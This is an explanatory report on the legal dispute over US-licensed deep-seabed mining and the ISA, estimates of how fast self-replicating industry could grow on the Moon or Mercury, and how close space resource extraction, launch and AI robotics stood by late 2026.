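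Companies made little use of the American licensing system for seabed mining until March 2025, when The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would apply for permission to mine. The ISA's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, responded that any unilateral mining would violate international law. On 24 April, President Trump signed an executive order to promote seabed mining in American waters and beyond. Applicants had previously needed an exploration licence before they could seek a permit for commercial recovery. In January 2026 NOAA let eligible companies apply for both together, according to ECO Magazine's *NOAA Accelerates Permitting Timeline for Deep Seabed Mining Applications*.

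The Metals Company is pursuing two applications, both in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a field of nodules between Hawaii and Mexico. The figures below come from JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* for the USA-A site and Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA Consolidated Application for Nodule Recovery* for USA-B.

| Site | Permission sought | Area | Estimated nodules |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA-A | Exploration licence and commercial recovery permit | 65,000 km² | 619 million tonnes |
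| USA-B | Exploration licence | 122,000 km² | 1.02 billion tonnes |

USA-A is the more advanced. NOAA received the combined application on 19 March 2026, and on 28 April it found that the company had supplied the required information. The trade magazine WorkBoat notes that this finding is not an approval, and in July the American delegation told the ISA that its government had not approved any application. Public comments closed on 19 October. On 9 November the company, which still had neither the licence nor the permit, said it expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

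NOAA announced in August that it would prepare an environmental impact statement for USA-B. Conservation groups have sued NOAA for certifying an exploration application from the company without releasing documents they say the public has a right to see. Other companies have also applied, and by October the areas they sought under American law rivalled the ISA's licences in size, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*.

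The American government is also leasing seabed in its own waters, where the ISA has no role. In November 2026 it awarded its first exploration leases there, after a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, according to Tomassoni's *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (2026). Within days, a federal court halted the administration's seabed mining plans in the Pacific because regulators had not assessed the risks to endangered species, according to Common Dreams' *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US* (2026). Those leases do not affect the applications for the Area, but the ruling shows that a country's own courts can also delay mining.

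### Does the seabed regime bind a country that never joined?

The United States holds that the mining rules in UNCLOS are a contract among its parties, and that the older freedom of the high seas still applies to everyone else. Many ISA members answer that the Authority has exclusive control over the Area, so any mining without its permission is unlawful. This would bind the United States only if the rule against appropriating the seabed is part of customary law, which applies to states whether or not they have signed a treaty. In July, Carvalho proposed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, whether the rule is customary law. Most speakers liked the idea in principle, but they could not agree on the questions or the procedure and postponed the matter until 2027.

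Even if the United States wins that argument, other duties may remain. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, separates the rules on who may take the nodules from the rules on pollution. He argues that customary law obliges even a non-party to prevent pollution and to assess environmental effects before mining. (He also writes that the United States has begun to license commercial recovery, which runs ahead of what NOAA had actually approved.)

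Wang (2026), in *Combating unregulated mining*, suggests port controls and trade measures against unregulated mining, similar to those countries already use against ships that ignore fishing agreements. This seems more promising than waiting for a court, because ISA members could close their own ports and markets without American consent. It would achieve less if the miner could process and sell all its metal in the United States.

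The ISA has more direct power over the company's other subsidiaries, NORI and TOML, because they hold ISA contracts. The USA-A site overlaps their contract areas. Greenpeace argues that the group benefits from these contracts because they keep rival claims out of the area and the data collected under them supports the American application. Applications under the American law also overlap about 80,000 square kilometres that the ISA has reserved for the Enterprise, its planned mining arm, through which developing countries hope to take part in the industry.

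In July 2025 the Council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. In January 2026 Carvalho wrote to all 21 contractors to ask about possible breaches, including breaches of their duty to work within the UNCLOS system. All of them reported no breaches, and two called the request unlawful because the Legal and Technical Commission already monitors compliance.

NORI and TOML brought cases against the ISA in the Seabed Disputes Chamber and, at the end of May, asked the Chamber to suspend the inquiry. These are the Chamber's first contentious cases, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). On 18 July the Chamber ordered the ISA to follow due process, explain its procedure and clarify its questions so that the companies could answer them properly. It also told both sides not to aggravate the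 dispute. These orders are provisional and do not decide whether the companies broke their contracts.

Two days later the Council approved an extension of NORI's exploration contract. Several members stressed that their approval did not clear the company. The Council gave its experts until the end of the July 2027 session to supply the clarifications. NOAA could therefore decide on the mining permit months before the ISA finishes examining whether its contractors have done anything wrong.

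### Has mining overtaken the rules?

Rules for the seabed have lagged far behind companies' plans, even though an institution exists to write them. The ISA has worked on exploitation regulations for twelve years. Its members had already agreed that the Area was the common heritage of mankind, but they still had to agree on limits, payments and inspections. A company that could not wait applied to another regulator for a commercial permit before the ISA could offer one.

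Even so, nobody had begun commercial mining in the Area by mid-2026. The missing rules may have helped delay it, since contractors cited them as a reason for slowing exploration. Money probably mattered too. JD Supra reports that The Metals Company lost about $320 million in 2025 and ended the year with about $162 million in available funds. The ISA has had three decades to negotiate largely because deep-sea mining is expensive and difficult. If mining had been cheap in 2000, the only rules in place would have been the exploration regulations adopted that year.

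## How fast could self-replicating industry grow in space?

Unlike seabed mining, a self-replicating industry would use its output to build more machines like itself, so its capacity would compound. Engineers have studied this idea for the Moon since at least 1980. Their work suggests that once such an industry could make nearly all its own parts, it could double in size about every year. Getting a first factory to that point might take decades, and nobody has done it.

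### How one factory would build another

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), based on a ten-week summer study in 1980, describes a hypothetical 100-tonne "seed" factory that would be landed on the Moon and left to operate using local materials. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe the steps.

Robots spend the first year unpacking and setting up. They put up a small solar array for temporary power, set out radio beacons to navigate by, and level the ground. Five paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight and cast it into basalt slabs, which form a platform. Other robots move the main computer to the centre of the platform, raise a canopy of solar cells over it and assemble the factory underneath.

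Mining robots then dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and carry the soil to a chemical plant, which separates out metals and other useful materials. A fabrication section casts the materials into parts and finishes them with lasers. Assembly robots fit the parts together, inspect the results and install the new machines at the factory's edge. The waste goes back into the pit, and the new machines join the work.

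Freitas and Zachary assumed that the seed could make its own mass in machinery every year. If each factory built one complete copy a year, and the copy started work only when complete, the industry would be making about 13 million tonnes a year by the eighteenth year after landing. Their published figure is more than 4 billion tonnes a year, roughly the world's industrial output at the time. It is higher because they assumed that every new machine would help build the next one as soon as it was ready, so capacity grew about 2.7-fold each year instead of doubling. Changing that one assumption changes the result 300-fold after 18 years, which is a good reason to distrust any single figure from such a calculation.

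### Why the last few per cent matter

An industry's closure is the share of its own parts, usually by mass, that it can make without supplies from Earth. Freitas and Zachary cite earlier studies of space manufacturing that put achievable closure at 90 to 96 per cent. Engineers sometimes call the rest "vitamin parts", which are light, hard-to-make items such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

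At 95 per cent closure, each 100 tonnes of new plant needs 5 tonnes from Earth, so each doubling of the industry needs twice the imports of the one before. The table shows these imports for an industry that starts with 100 tonnes of plant.

| Closure | Imports per 100 tonnes of new plant | Imports during the 10th doubling | Imports during the 20th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 5,120 tonnes | 5.2 million tonnes |
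| 95% | 5 tonnes | 2,560 tonnes | 2.6 million tonnes |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 512 tonnes | 524,000 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tonnes | 51 tonnes | 52,000 tonnes |

Eventually rockets cannot deliver parts fast enough to sustain exponential growth. If they could deliver 1,000 tonnes of parts a year, an industry with 95 per cent closure could add at most 20,000 tonnes of plant a year, however large it already was. Raising closure to 99 per cent would lift that limit to 100,000 tonnes, the same gain as launching five times as many rockets.

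The last few per cent are also the hardest to get from the ground. Freitas and Zachary calculated that a factory using the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would have to process nearly 3,000 tonnes of lunar soil per tonne of product to obtain all of them, because some are rare on the Moon. Their own design used only 18 elements and needed 45 tonnes. In both cases, 2 to 14 tonnes were enough for 90 per cent closure. A designer can therefore avoid much of the digging by importing the rare elements or doing without them.

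Besides having the right elements, the factory must make every part in sufficient numbers and fast enough, and it needs its own energy and control systems. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper from Carleton University, treats near-complete closure of matter, energy and information as the most critical issue for self-replication.

### Starting with less than a full factory

NASA's seed would have been heavy and complicated. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016), Metzger, Muscatello and two other NASA researchers proposed sending a smaller one that could not copy itself at first. The first shipment would be about 7.7 tonnes of excavators, chemical plants, 3D printers and robots. These would build a second generation of machines from poor-quality alloys, each weighing 2.5 times as much as the original machine for the same job.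 Each later generation would improve on the last, roughly as industry on Earth did between the 1700s and today, until the sixth could make everything locally.

People on Earth would operate the robots at first, with a delay of about 2.5 seconds. The robots would take over more of the work with each generation.

In the model, if manufacturing runs at half its maximum rate, 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years grows into 156 tonnes of plant with 60 humanoid robots. At the maximum rate, the industry needs more imported electronics, which raises the landed mass to 41 tonnes, but the industry ends with as much as 40,000 tonnes of plant and 100,000 robots. Metzger and colleagues then assume that the industry triples every year, and calculate that it would use more energy than the United States within another 11 years.

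These results depend heavily on a few inputs:

- **Printing speed.** The main cases assume that each 3D printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour. Commercial printers at the time managed 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms. At that speed a generation could take ten years instead of two, although casting parts in moulds might be much faster.
- **Sunlight.** Some peaks near the lunar poles might supply solar power for 70 per cent of the time. Cutting this to 40 per cent, as at sites nearer the equator, reduces the final size of the industry more than tenfold.
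- **Robot speed.** If the robots take three times as long to assemble a machine, the landed mass doubles to about 83 tonnes, unless the operators accept a delay of six to eight years.

Metzger and colleagues estimated that launching the 12 tonnes would cost about $0.5 billion, counting only the trip to low Earth orbit. They left out the cost of developing the machines and paying the operators, which could easily exceed the launch cost. They called their assessment "very rough". A follow-up, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), still described the industry as feasible but put the time needed to establish it at several decades.

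### Taking Mercury apart

The most extreme estimate comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which examines how easily a civilisation could send probes to other galaxies. Launching the probes would take most of the Sun's energy output, so the paper proposes dismantling Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. It calls this exploratory engineering, the study of designs that known physics allows but nobody can yet build.

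The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. It assumes that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power, a tenth of that power launches material into space, and half of the planet's material is suitable for making solar collectors. It also assumes that turning the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the next round. On these assumptions, the planet is fully dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the final four years.

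In five years, the first square kilometre of panels could power the launch of enough material for nearly 700 square kilometres of collectors. At that rate, about six five-year rounds would produce enough collectors to surround the Sun. But this calculation treats energy as the main constraint. It does not separately model the mines, launchers and factories, which would have to multiply just as quickly.

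It also leaves out most of the heat problem. Armstrong and Sandberg worried about cooling the planet's core, but *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a later blog post, points out that the surface would overheat too. If all the Sun's power reached Mercury and turned into heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant material the post considers melts at around 4,000 kelvin. By the same formula, taking the planet apart would take about 850 years if the equipment had to stay below 2,000 kelvin, near the melting point of the planet's rock and iron, and more than 50 years at 4,000 kelvin.

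Mining many asteroids would spread the heat over a much larger area. Armstrong has since said in a recorded talk, *The far future of intelligent life*, that people would probably use large asteroids and that the work could go faster than in the paper. But the asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass, so the collectors would have to be much thinner.

Less ambitious plans are not necessarily quicker. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) proposed building collectors from Martian material and aimed only to match the Earth's energy use in 2019. It estimated that this would take about fifty years from the first launch. The two plans' timelines differ mostly because they assume different speeds at which machines can make and launch things, and nobody has measured those speeds on either planet.

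### Estimates from industry on Earth

More recent estimates start from existing factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates that the number of robots could initially double in around a year if AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies. It reaches that figure in two ways.

One way to estimate the growth rate is to compare the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it could in principle reproduce that capital in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

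The other method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's pace, would do work worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. New robots would also need new factories, which lengthens the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour shortens it to about one year.

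Davidson and Hadshar call this a rough note, and its appendix ends with a looser estimate of "a few years" for the doubling time. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. They also expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses much more detailed data. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. A steel mill, for example, buys ore, coal and electricity. Other tables record how much each industry owns in machinery and buildings, and how quickly these wear out.

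Binder replaces the human workers in these tables with robots and computers, and then asks how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything. In the simplest version, total output has to cover three uses:

*x = Ax + Dx + gBx*

Here *x* is the list of each industry's output. *Ax* is what the industries use up in production, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *gBx* is the new equipment they need to grow at the rate *g*. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest *g* at which all the industries can grow together.

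Suppose an economy has a single industry, in which producing $1 of goods a year uses up 40 cents of materials, wears out 5 cents of equipment and requires $1 of equipment in place. That leaves 55 cents to spend on new equipment, so the economy grows at a rate of 55 per cent a year and doubles in about 15 months.

With the real tables, Binder finds a doubling time of roughly a year. His technical version, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, gives nine months to 1.2 years, depending on how many hours a week the factories run. These figures allow for six months to put up a building and for rising mining costs. If people consume part of the output, the range becomes 1.2 to 2.2 years. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects, the economy still doubles in just over two years at today's factory hours.

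The current economy grows more slowly because there are not enough workers to staff many more factories, so it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes. Binder assumes 2017 production methods and no inventions beyond those needed to automate the work. He estimates that today's economy would take several years to switch to automated production, and that the first doubling of electricity generation would take about four years.

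Both estimates depend on AI that can do essentially all the work people do. Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview from Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder had shown an industrial explosion was possible but had said "very little" about how likely it was. That seems fair, since the tables estimate how fast an automated economy might grow without establishing whether anyone will build one.

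### Would the same speed be possible in space?

Davidson, Hadshar and Binder all model industry on Earth, so applying their yearly doubling to the Moon or the asteroids is a fairly large further inference.

Binder's 400 industries already supply each other with everything they need, so his economy has full closure from the start. A lunar industry would start with a handful of machines and import everything else it needed. It would also have no air, rivers, ports or nearby repair shops. His method could work for the Moon in principle, but it would need a table of lunar production methods, and there is no lunar industry to survey.

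His slower results are probably a better guide, because a lunar industry would have no fossil fuels. He finds that an economy on Earth that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double, since solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants need more equipment.

Rapid growth on Earth would make growth in space easier in one way. An automated economy that doubled every year or two could build far more rockets and vitamin parts, which would raise the import ceiling described above. Industry in space could then grow quickly for some time even with quite poor closure.

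### What could slow it down

Electronics make up about 5 per cent of the mass of Metzger and colleagues' first set of machines, so an industry that made everything else could produce roughly 95 per cent of its own mass. Their plan leaves chip-making until the fifth generation of machines, after the robots have built dust-free laboratories. Some readers of Binder's technical version thought advanced chips might be the main bottleneck even on Earth, because chip factories are complex and take a long time to build. Binder replied that chip factories are only a small share of the equipment an economy needs, so it could build extra ones.

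That reply works less well on the Moon, because a chip factory is a small share of the American economy but would be far too much for a 100-tonne lunar plant. A better reply there is that chips are light enough to import. If they made up a thousandth of the plant's mass, its tenth doubling would need only about 51 tonnes of them. Imported chips would become a serious limit once the industry reached millions of tonnes.

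Machines in a vacuum get rid of heat mostly by radiating it. A surface at 27°C radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so NASA's seed factory, with a nominal power of 1.7 megawatts, would need at least 3,700 square metres of radiator, about a third of the area of its platform. Larger factories would need proportionally more, which adds cost but does not stop growth until an industry starts to cover a whole moon or planet.

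**Power.** On most of the Moon, night lasts about two weeks, so a factory there must store energy, use a nuclear reactor or shut down until sunrise. Sunlight in the asteroid belt is steadier but only about a seventh as strong as on the Moon, so the same factory would need several times the collector area.

**Scarce elements.** Lunar soil has very little carbon, nitrogen or hydrogen. Metzger and colleagues would take these from polar ice, but they expect the ice to run short and would move the industry to the asteroids as soon as possible. Binder finds that mining is only about 1 per cent of output on Earth, so even much poorer ores would barely slow growth. A reader objected that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Designers would presumably use less of both, as Freitas and Zachary did in designing their 18-element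 factory.

A fuel-efficient trip from Earth to Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, takes more than a year. Metzger and colleagues would send 72 tonnes of equipment there in six spacecraft, burning about 1,400 tonnes of propellant made on the Moon. If each new seed can support itself after it arrives, the trip delays it only once. If it still needs parts it can't make, any unexpected breakage could mean waiting a year or more for a replacement. The signal delay also rules out remote control, so the robots would have to deal with unexpected problems themselves.

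Wear slows growth because a factory must replace worn-out machines before it can add new ones. A factory that would double in size every year without wear would take about three and a half years to double if half of its equipment wore out each year. If equipment wore out as fast as the factory could make it, the factory would never grow. Lunar dust is abrasive, and nobody knows how long a full set of mining and manufacturing machines would last in it.

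One reader asked Binder who would be "buying a car every other day" in an economy that doubled so often. Others answered that growth does not require consumers, because owners might build more factories to keep up with a rival, and states might do so for military reasons. That answer is reasonable for an existing industry that costs its owners little to expand, but weaker for the first seed, which someone must fund years before it produces anything. A company would need a customer for water, fuel or metal in space, while a government might pay for strategic reasons alone.

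### Could anyone build the first one?

The sceptics' best argument is that all the fast estimates assume a first factory that can already make nearly everything it needs, and no one has shown how small such a factory can be. When engineers add a machine to make a missing part, that machine has parts of its own, which may require yet more machines. Freitas and Zachary explained that the list of parts stays finite only if making each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part. They concluded that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

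Industry on Earth makes all its own machines, so full closure is clearly possible at some size. But the minimum size might be millions of tonnes, and we can infer little from the world economy about whether 100 tonnes would be enough.

NASA's team wanted work to start at once, but 46 years later there is still no lunar factory. Some obstacles have shrunk since then. Metzger and colleagues' first excavators weigh 350 kilograms in total, compared with 4.4 tonnes for the mining robots in the NASA design, and 3D printers can replace some specialised equipment. Control used to be one of the hardest parts. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) considered a fully robotic factory beyond current technology and proposed that astronauts guide the factory instead. According to Binder, by August 2026 language models were running robot arms and flying drones, and other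 AI systems had learned to fold laundry and assemble boxes.

Better AI would also help with the design work, and it need not do every job. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. People on Earth could do the remaining tasks on the Moon by remote control. However, refining, casting and chip-making would still have to be tested in lunar conditions, and AI cannot shorten a two-year test to see what breaks.

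A 100-tonne plant would need a little over 13 doublings to reach a million tonnes. This would take about 13 years if it doubled every year, 40 years if it doubled every three years and 66 years if it doubled every five. A year seems too short for the early doublings, when the machines would be crude and many parts would still come from Earth. A doubling time of two to five years is a more cautious guess, although growth could be faster if industry on Earth had already automated. These figures exclude the years spent getting the first factory to work.

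## How close is extraction in space today?

As of early December 2026, nobody has mined anything in space for use or sale. Missions have brought less than 400 kilograms of rock and dust back to Earth, and astronauts gathered nearly all of it more than fifty years ago. No lander has sampled the ice at the lunar poles. Rockets and AI have improved much faster in the past year than mining equipment.

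### What has flown

| Mission | Source | Returned | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 11 to 17 (US, crewed) | Moon | 1969–72 | 382 kg |
| Luna 16, 20 and 24 (Soviet Union) | Moon | 1970–76 | about 0.3 kg |
| Chang'e-5 (China) | Moon, near side | 2020 | 1.73 kg |
| Chang'e-6 (China) | Moon, far side | 2024 | 1.94 kg |
| Hayabusa (Japan) | Asteroid Itokawa | 2010 | under 0.001 g |
| Hayabusa2 (Japan) | Asteroid Ryugu | 2020 | 5.4 g |
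| OSIRIS-REx (US) | Asteroid Bennu | 2023 | 121.6 g |

Robots account for only about 4 kilograms of the total in the table. By Freitas and Zachary's figures, NASA's hypothetical 100-tonne lunar factory would have to dig up about 4,500 tonnes of soil to build one copy of itself, which is more than ten thousand times that total.

All these missions collected material to study. The closest step to resource extraction so far was on Mars, where MOXIE, an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover, made oxygen from carbon dioxide in the air. It produced 122 grams in 16 runs between 2021 and 2023, about a seventh of what an astronaut needs each day.

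The first attempt to drill for ice on the Moon failed. In March 2025 the American company Intuitive Machines landed a NASA drill near the south pole, but the lander came to rest on its side in a crater. The drill moved as designed but had no soil to dig into, and the mission ended within about a day. The evidence for ice still comes from instruments in orbit and from a 2009 experiment. In that experiment, NASA crashed a rocket stage into a dark crater and found roughly 5 or 6 per cent water in the debris.

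Asteroid mining companies have achieved even less. Planetary Resources put a few small test satellites into Earth orbit before it ran short of money, and a blockchain company bought it in 2018. AstroForge, a Californian start-up, launched a miniature refinery into Earth orbit in 2023 but could not get it working. Its second spacecraft was supposed to photograph an asteroid, but the company lost contact with it soon after launch in February 2025.

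The big advance of 2026 was in launch. Starship, the giant rocket that SpaceX wants to make fully reusable, first reached orbit on 28 September, on its 14th test flight. Boyle's *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* (2026) reports that one engine on each stage shut down early and that the ship completed nearly two orbits, fewer than planned. On the next flight, on 13 and 14 November, the ship released 26 satellites and returned after about 22 and a half hours, and the launch tower caught it in its mechanical arms, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026). The booster missed its planned catch and came down in the Gulf of Mexico. SpaceX had already caught three boosters of an earlier version and flown two of them again, according to David's *Starship Flight 15* (2026), so it has recovered both halves of the rocket, though not on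 the same flight.

A Starship bound for the Moon would have to refill in orbit from other Starships. That means moving hundreds of tonnes of supercold methane and oxygen between two docked ships, possibly over several tanker flights. Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026) reported in late August that SpaceX had moved a few tonnes of oxygen between one ship's own tanks but had not tried a transfer between ships. Neither of the two flights since then involved a second ship. Until someone shows that such transfers work, deliveries to the Moon will not become cheap, even if launches to Earth orbit do.

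### What has funding

**Lunar bases.** NASA wants a base near the Moon's south pole by 2032. In November it unveiled contracts worth up to $10 billion to launch and deliver cargo, according to *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts* (Dinner, 2026). Aviation Week's *NASA Updates Moon Base Plan Spanning Rover to Rides* (2026) puts the potential value above $11 billion. Both figures are upper limits on what NASA might order, and the contracts pay for transport, not mining. Still, mining companies now have no customer on the Moon for water and oxygen, and a base would give them one.

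The American schedule has already slipped. NASA originally planned for Artemis III to land astronauts on the Moon, but in February 2026 it changed the mission to a docking test with commercial landers. The test is on track for mid-2027, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). The crew will stay in low Earth orbit, and NASA and its partners are preparing landers for Moon missions in 2028, according to Beckinger (2026), in *NASA, Partners Accelerate Lander Development for 2028 Moon Missions*.

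China aims to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030 and to build a basic base there with Russia by about 2035. American policy, military and technical specialists at an October 2025 workshop thought it increasingly likely that China would reach the Moon by 2030 and that the United States would not (Wesson, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Strategic Competition in Space and Space in Strategic Competition*). But China has had delays too.

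**Ice.** China's next lunar probe, Chang'e-7, combines an orbiter, a lander, a rover and a hopping robot. It will survey resources at the south pole and explore permanently shadowed craters, according to Xinhua's *Carrier rocket for China's Chang'e-7 lunar probe arrives at launch site* (2026). On 23 August, with the rocket already at the launch site, the China Manned Space Agency announced that the probe did not meet launch conditions, but gave no technical reason. The launch has moved to 2027, according to Kovac's *China delays ambitious Chang'e 7 mission to find water on the moon* (2026).

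NASA planned to land its ice-prospecting rover, VIPER, in 2023, cancelled it in 2024 and revived it in 2025. A Blue Origin lander is due to deliver it in late 2027. The Griffin lander, which was originally meant to carry VIPER, is now due to leave for Nobile Crater without it in late 2026, according to Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026), which lists four more commercial landers planned for 2027. VIPER and Chang'e-7 would only look for ice and measure it, so producing useful amounts of water will require a later mission.

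**Oxygen and metals.** Lunar soil is more than 40 per cent oxygen by mass, but the oxygen is bound up in minerals. Blue Origin melts simulated soil and passes an electric current through it, which releases the oxygen and separates out iron, silicon and aluminium. The company has made solar cells from the products. NASA awarded it about $35 million in 2023 to develop the process, and Blue Origin planned an autonomous demonstration on Earth for 2026. This is probably the funded project closest to what a self-replicating factory would need, because it yields both solar cells and metal. China's Chang'e-8 mission, scheduled for about 2029, is meant to run a smaller test on the Moon itself by trying to make bricks from the soil.

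**Helium-3.** The Seattle company Interlune wants to mine the Moon for helium-3, a rare form of helium used in some refrigerators that keep quantum computers very cold. The US Department of Energy has ordered three litres for delivery by 2029. That is about 0.4 grams, but lunar soil contains only a few parts per billion of helium-3, so Interlune might have to process around 100 tonnes of soil to fill the order. Interlune and the equipment maker Vermeer have built a prototype excavator designed to take in that much soil in an hour.

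The extraction step is at an earlier stage. In August Interlune (2026) announced that it had implanted ordinary helium in simulated lunar soil and extracted it in a laboratory on Earth. Boyle (2026) reports in *Interlune raises $5M for initiatives that go beyond mining the moon* that the company raised another $5 million the following month and is widening its business to lunar infrastructure. Five million dollars is very little for a company that hopes to run a mine on the Moon within a few years.

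### What companies have only announced

SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. Pirate Wires (2026), a publication sympathetic to Musk, connects the purchase to the limited supply of energy on Earth and to local opposition to data centres. A few days earlier, SpaceX had asked the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres. Musk then put the Moon ahead of Mars in the company's plans. He talked of a "self-growing city" there in less than ten years. It would have factories that make AI satellites and an electromagnetic launcher to throw them into space, though no part of such a factory has been launched.

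Computing in orbit is further along than manufacturing on the Moon. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, reports that Google and SpaceX have programmes and that a start-up, Starcloud, already runs one advanced Nvidia chip in orbit. Starcloud has raised $250 million on plans for 88,000 satellites with 20 gigawatts of computing power. Leicht estimates that each gigawatt would take 250 launches of a Starship-type rocket, so Starcloud's plan would take about 5,000 launches, or nearly 14 years at one a day. Starship had reached orbit only twice by mid-November. Leicht also lists cooling, fast links between satellites and maintenance as unsolved problems, though he thinks the industry has a fair chance of solving them.

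These satellites would use sunlight and orbits but no space resources, since factories on Earth would make all their parts. They matter here mainly because thousands of launches would make rockets cheaper, and because a company that needed millions of tonnes of solar panels in space would have a reason to try making them on the Moon.

In July 2026, the Japanese company ispace, whose first two lunar landers crashed in 2023 and 2025, booked 500 kilograms of cargo space on a Starship mission to the Moon, according to *Japanese company books 1,100 pounds of cargo space on SpaceX Starship mission* (Dinner, 2026).

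### What AI already does

The most established use of AI in space is navigation. Signals to Mars can take more than 20 minutes each way, so the Perseverance rover steers itself around rocks and has driven autonomously for about 90 per cent of its journey. Engineers on Earth usually choose its waypoints. In December 2025 they had Anthropic's Claude plan two drives from orbital images, checked the plans in simulation, and sent the rover about 450 metres along the routes. Chinese landers also use onboard software to choose a safe landing spot in the last moments of descent.

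AI also helps design hardware. NASA engineers use commercial software to generate brackets and other structural parts, which can weigh as little as a third as much as conventionally designed ones. A person still sets the requirements and checks the result.

Mining and manufacture would need robots that can handle objects and deal with surprises. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported progress on handling objects. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. In a harder test, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

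A robot that fails once in 25 tries can be very useful in a factory where someone can pick up a dropped part. If a lunar robot with the same failure rate had to complete 50 steps in a row, and any failure stopped the job, it would finish only about 13 per cent of the time. Robots can often try again, so the real figure would be higher, but a drill stuck in frozen soil might not allow a second try. Repairing an excavator in vacuum and abrasive dust is also much harder than packing parts on a production line. Today's robots look close to doing simple, repetitive work on the Moon with people supervising from Earth, but much further from running a mine unattended.

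### When could AI automate research and physical work?

Several prominent forecasters expect AI to take over most research within about two years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sharply shortened the group's estimates. Its forecasters all now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

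Google DeepMind's founders use different milestones for AI. Shane Legg puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 per cent, according to Digg's report of his forecast in November 2026. Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

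Current measurements suggest that AI is still some way from automating AI research. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, twice the share in March. Epoch AI, a research group, set a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. One model achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and another achieved 2 per cent. Both results would make sense if AI is improving quickly at well-defined tasks and more slowly at coming up with original ideas.

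Forecasts for physical work are rarer and much further apart. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not reach a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable until 2116. Those dates now look far too late for automating research, and the gap between them suggests that the wording of the question strongly affected the answers. For industry, Binder's estimate that the switch to automated production would take several years is more useful. If he is right and the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, much of industry on Earth could be automated by the early 2030s, about when NASA hopes to have its base.

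### Which steps has nobody shown?

A project to build a self-expanding industry on the Moon would meet these untested steps in roughly this order:

1. **Delivery.** Refuelling a large ship in orbit, then landing tens of tonnes of machinery at one site.
2. **Mining.** Finding a deposit of ice or ore by direct sampling, then digging it for months without a person on site to clear jams.
3. **Refining.** Turning lunar soil into oxygen, metal or glass on the Moon, with enough power to keep the plant going or restart it after a two-week night.
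4. **Manufacture.** Making a working machine part from that material on the Moon. Astronauts have 3D-printed parts on the International Space Station, but from supplies sent up from Earth.
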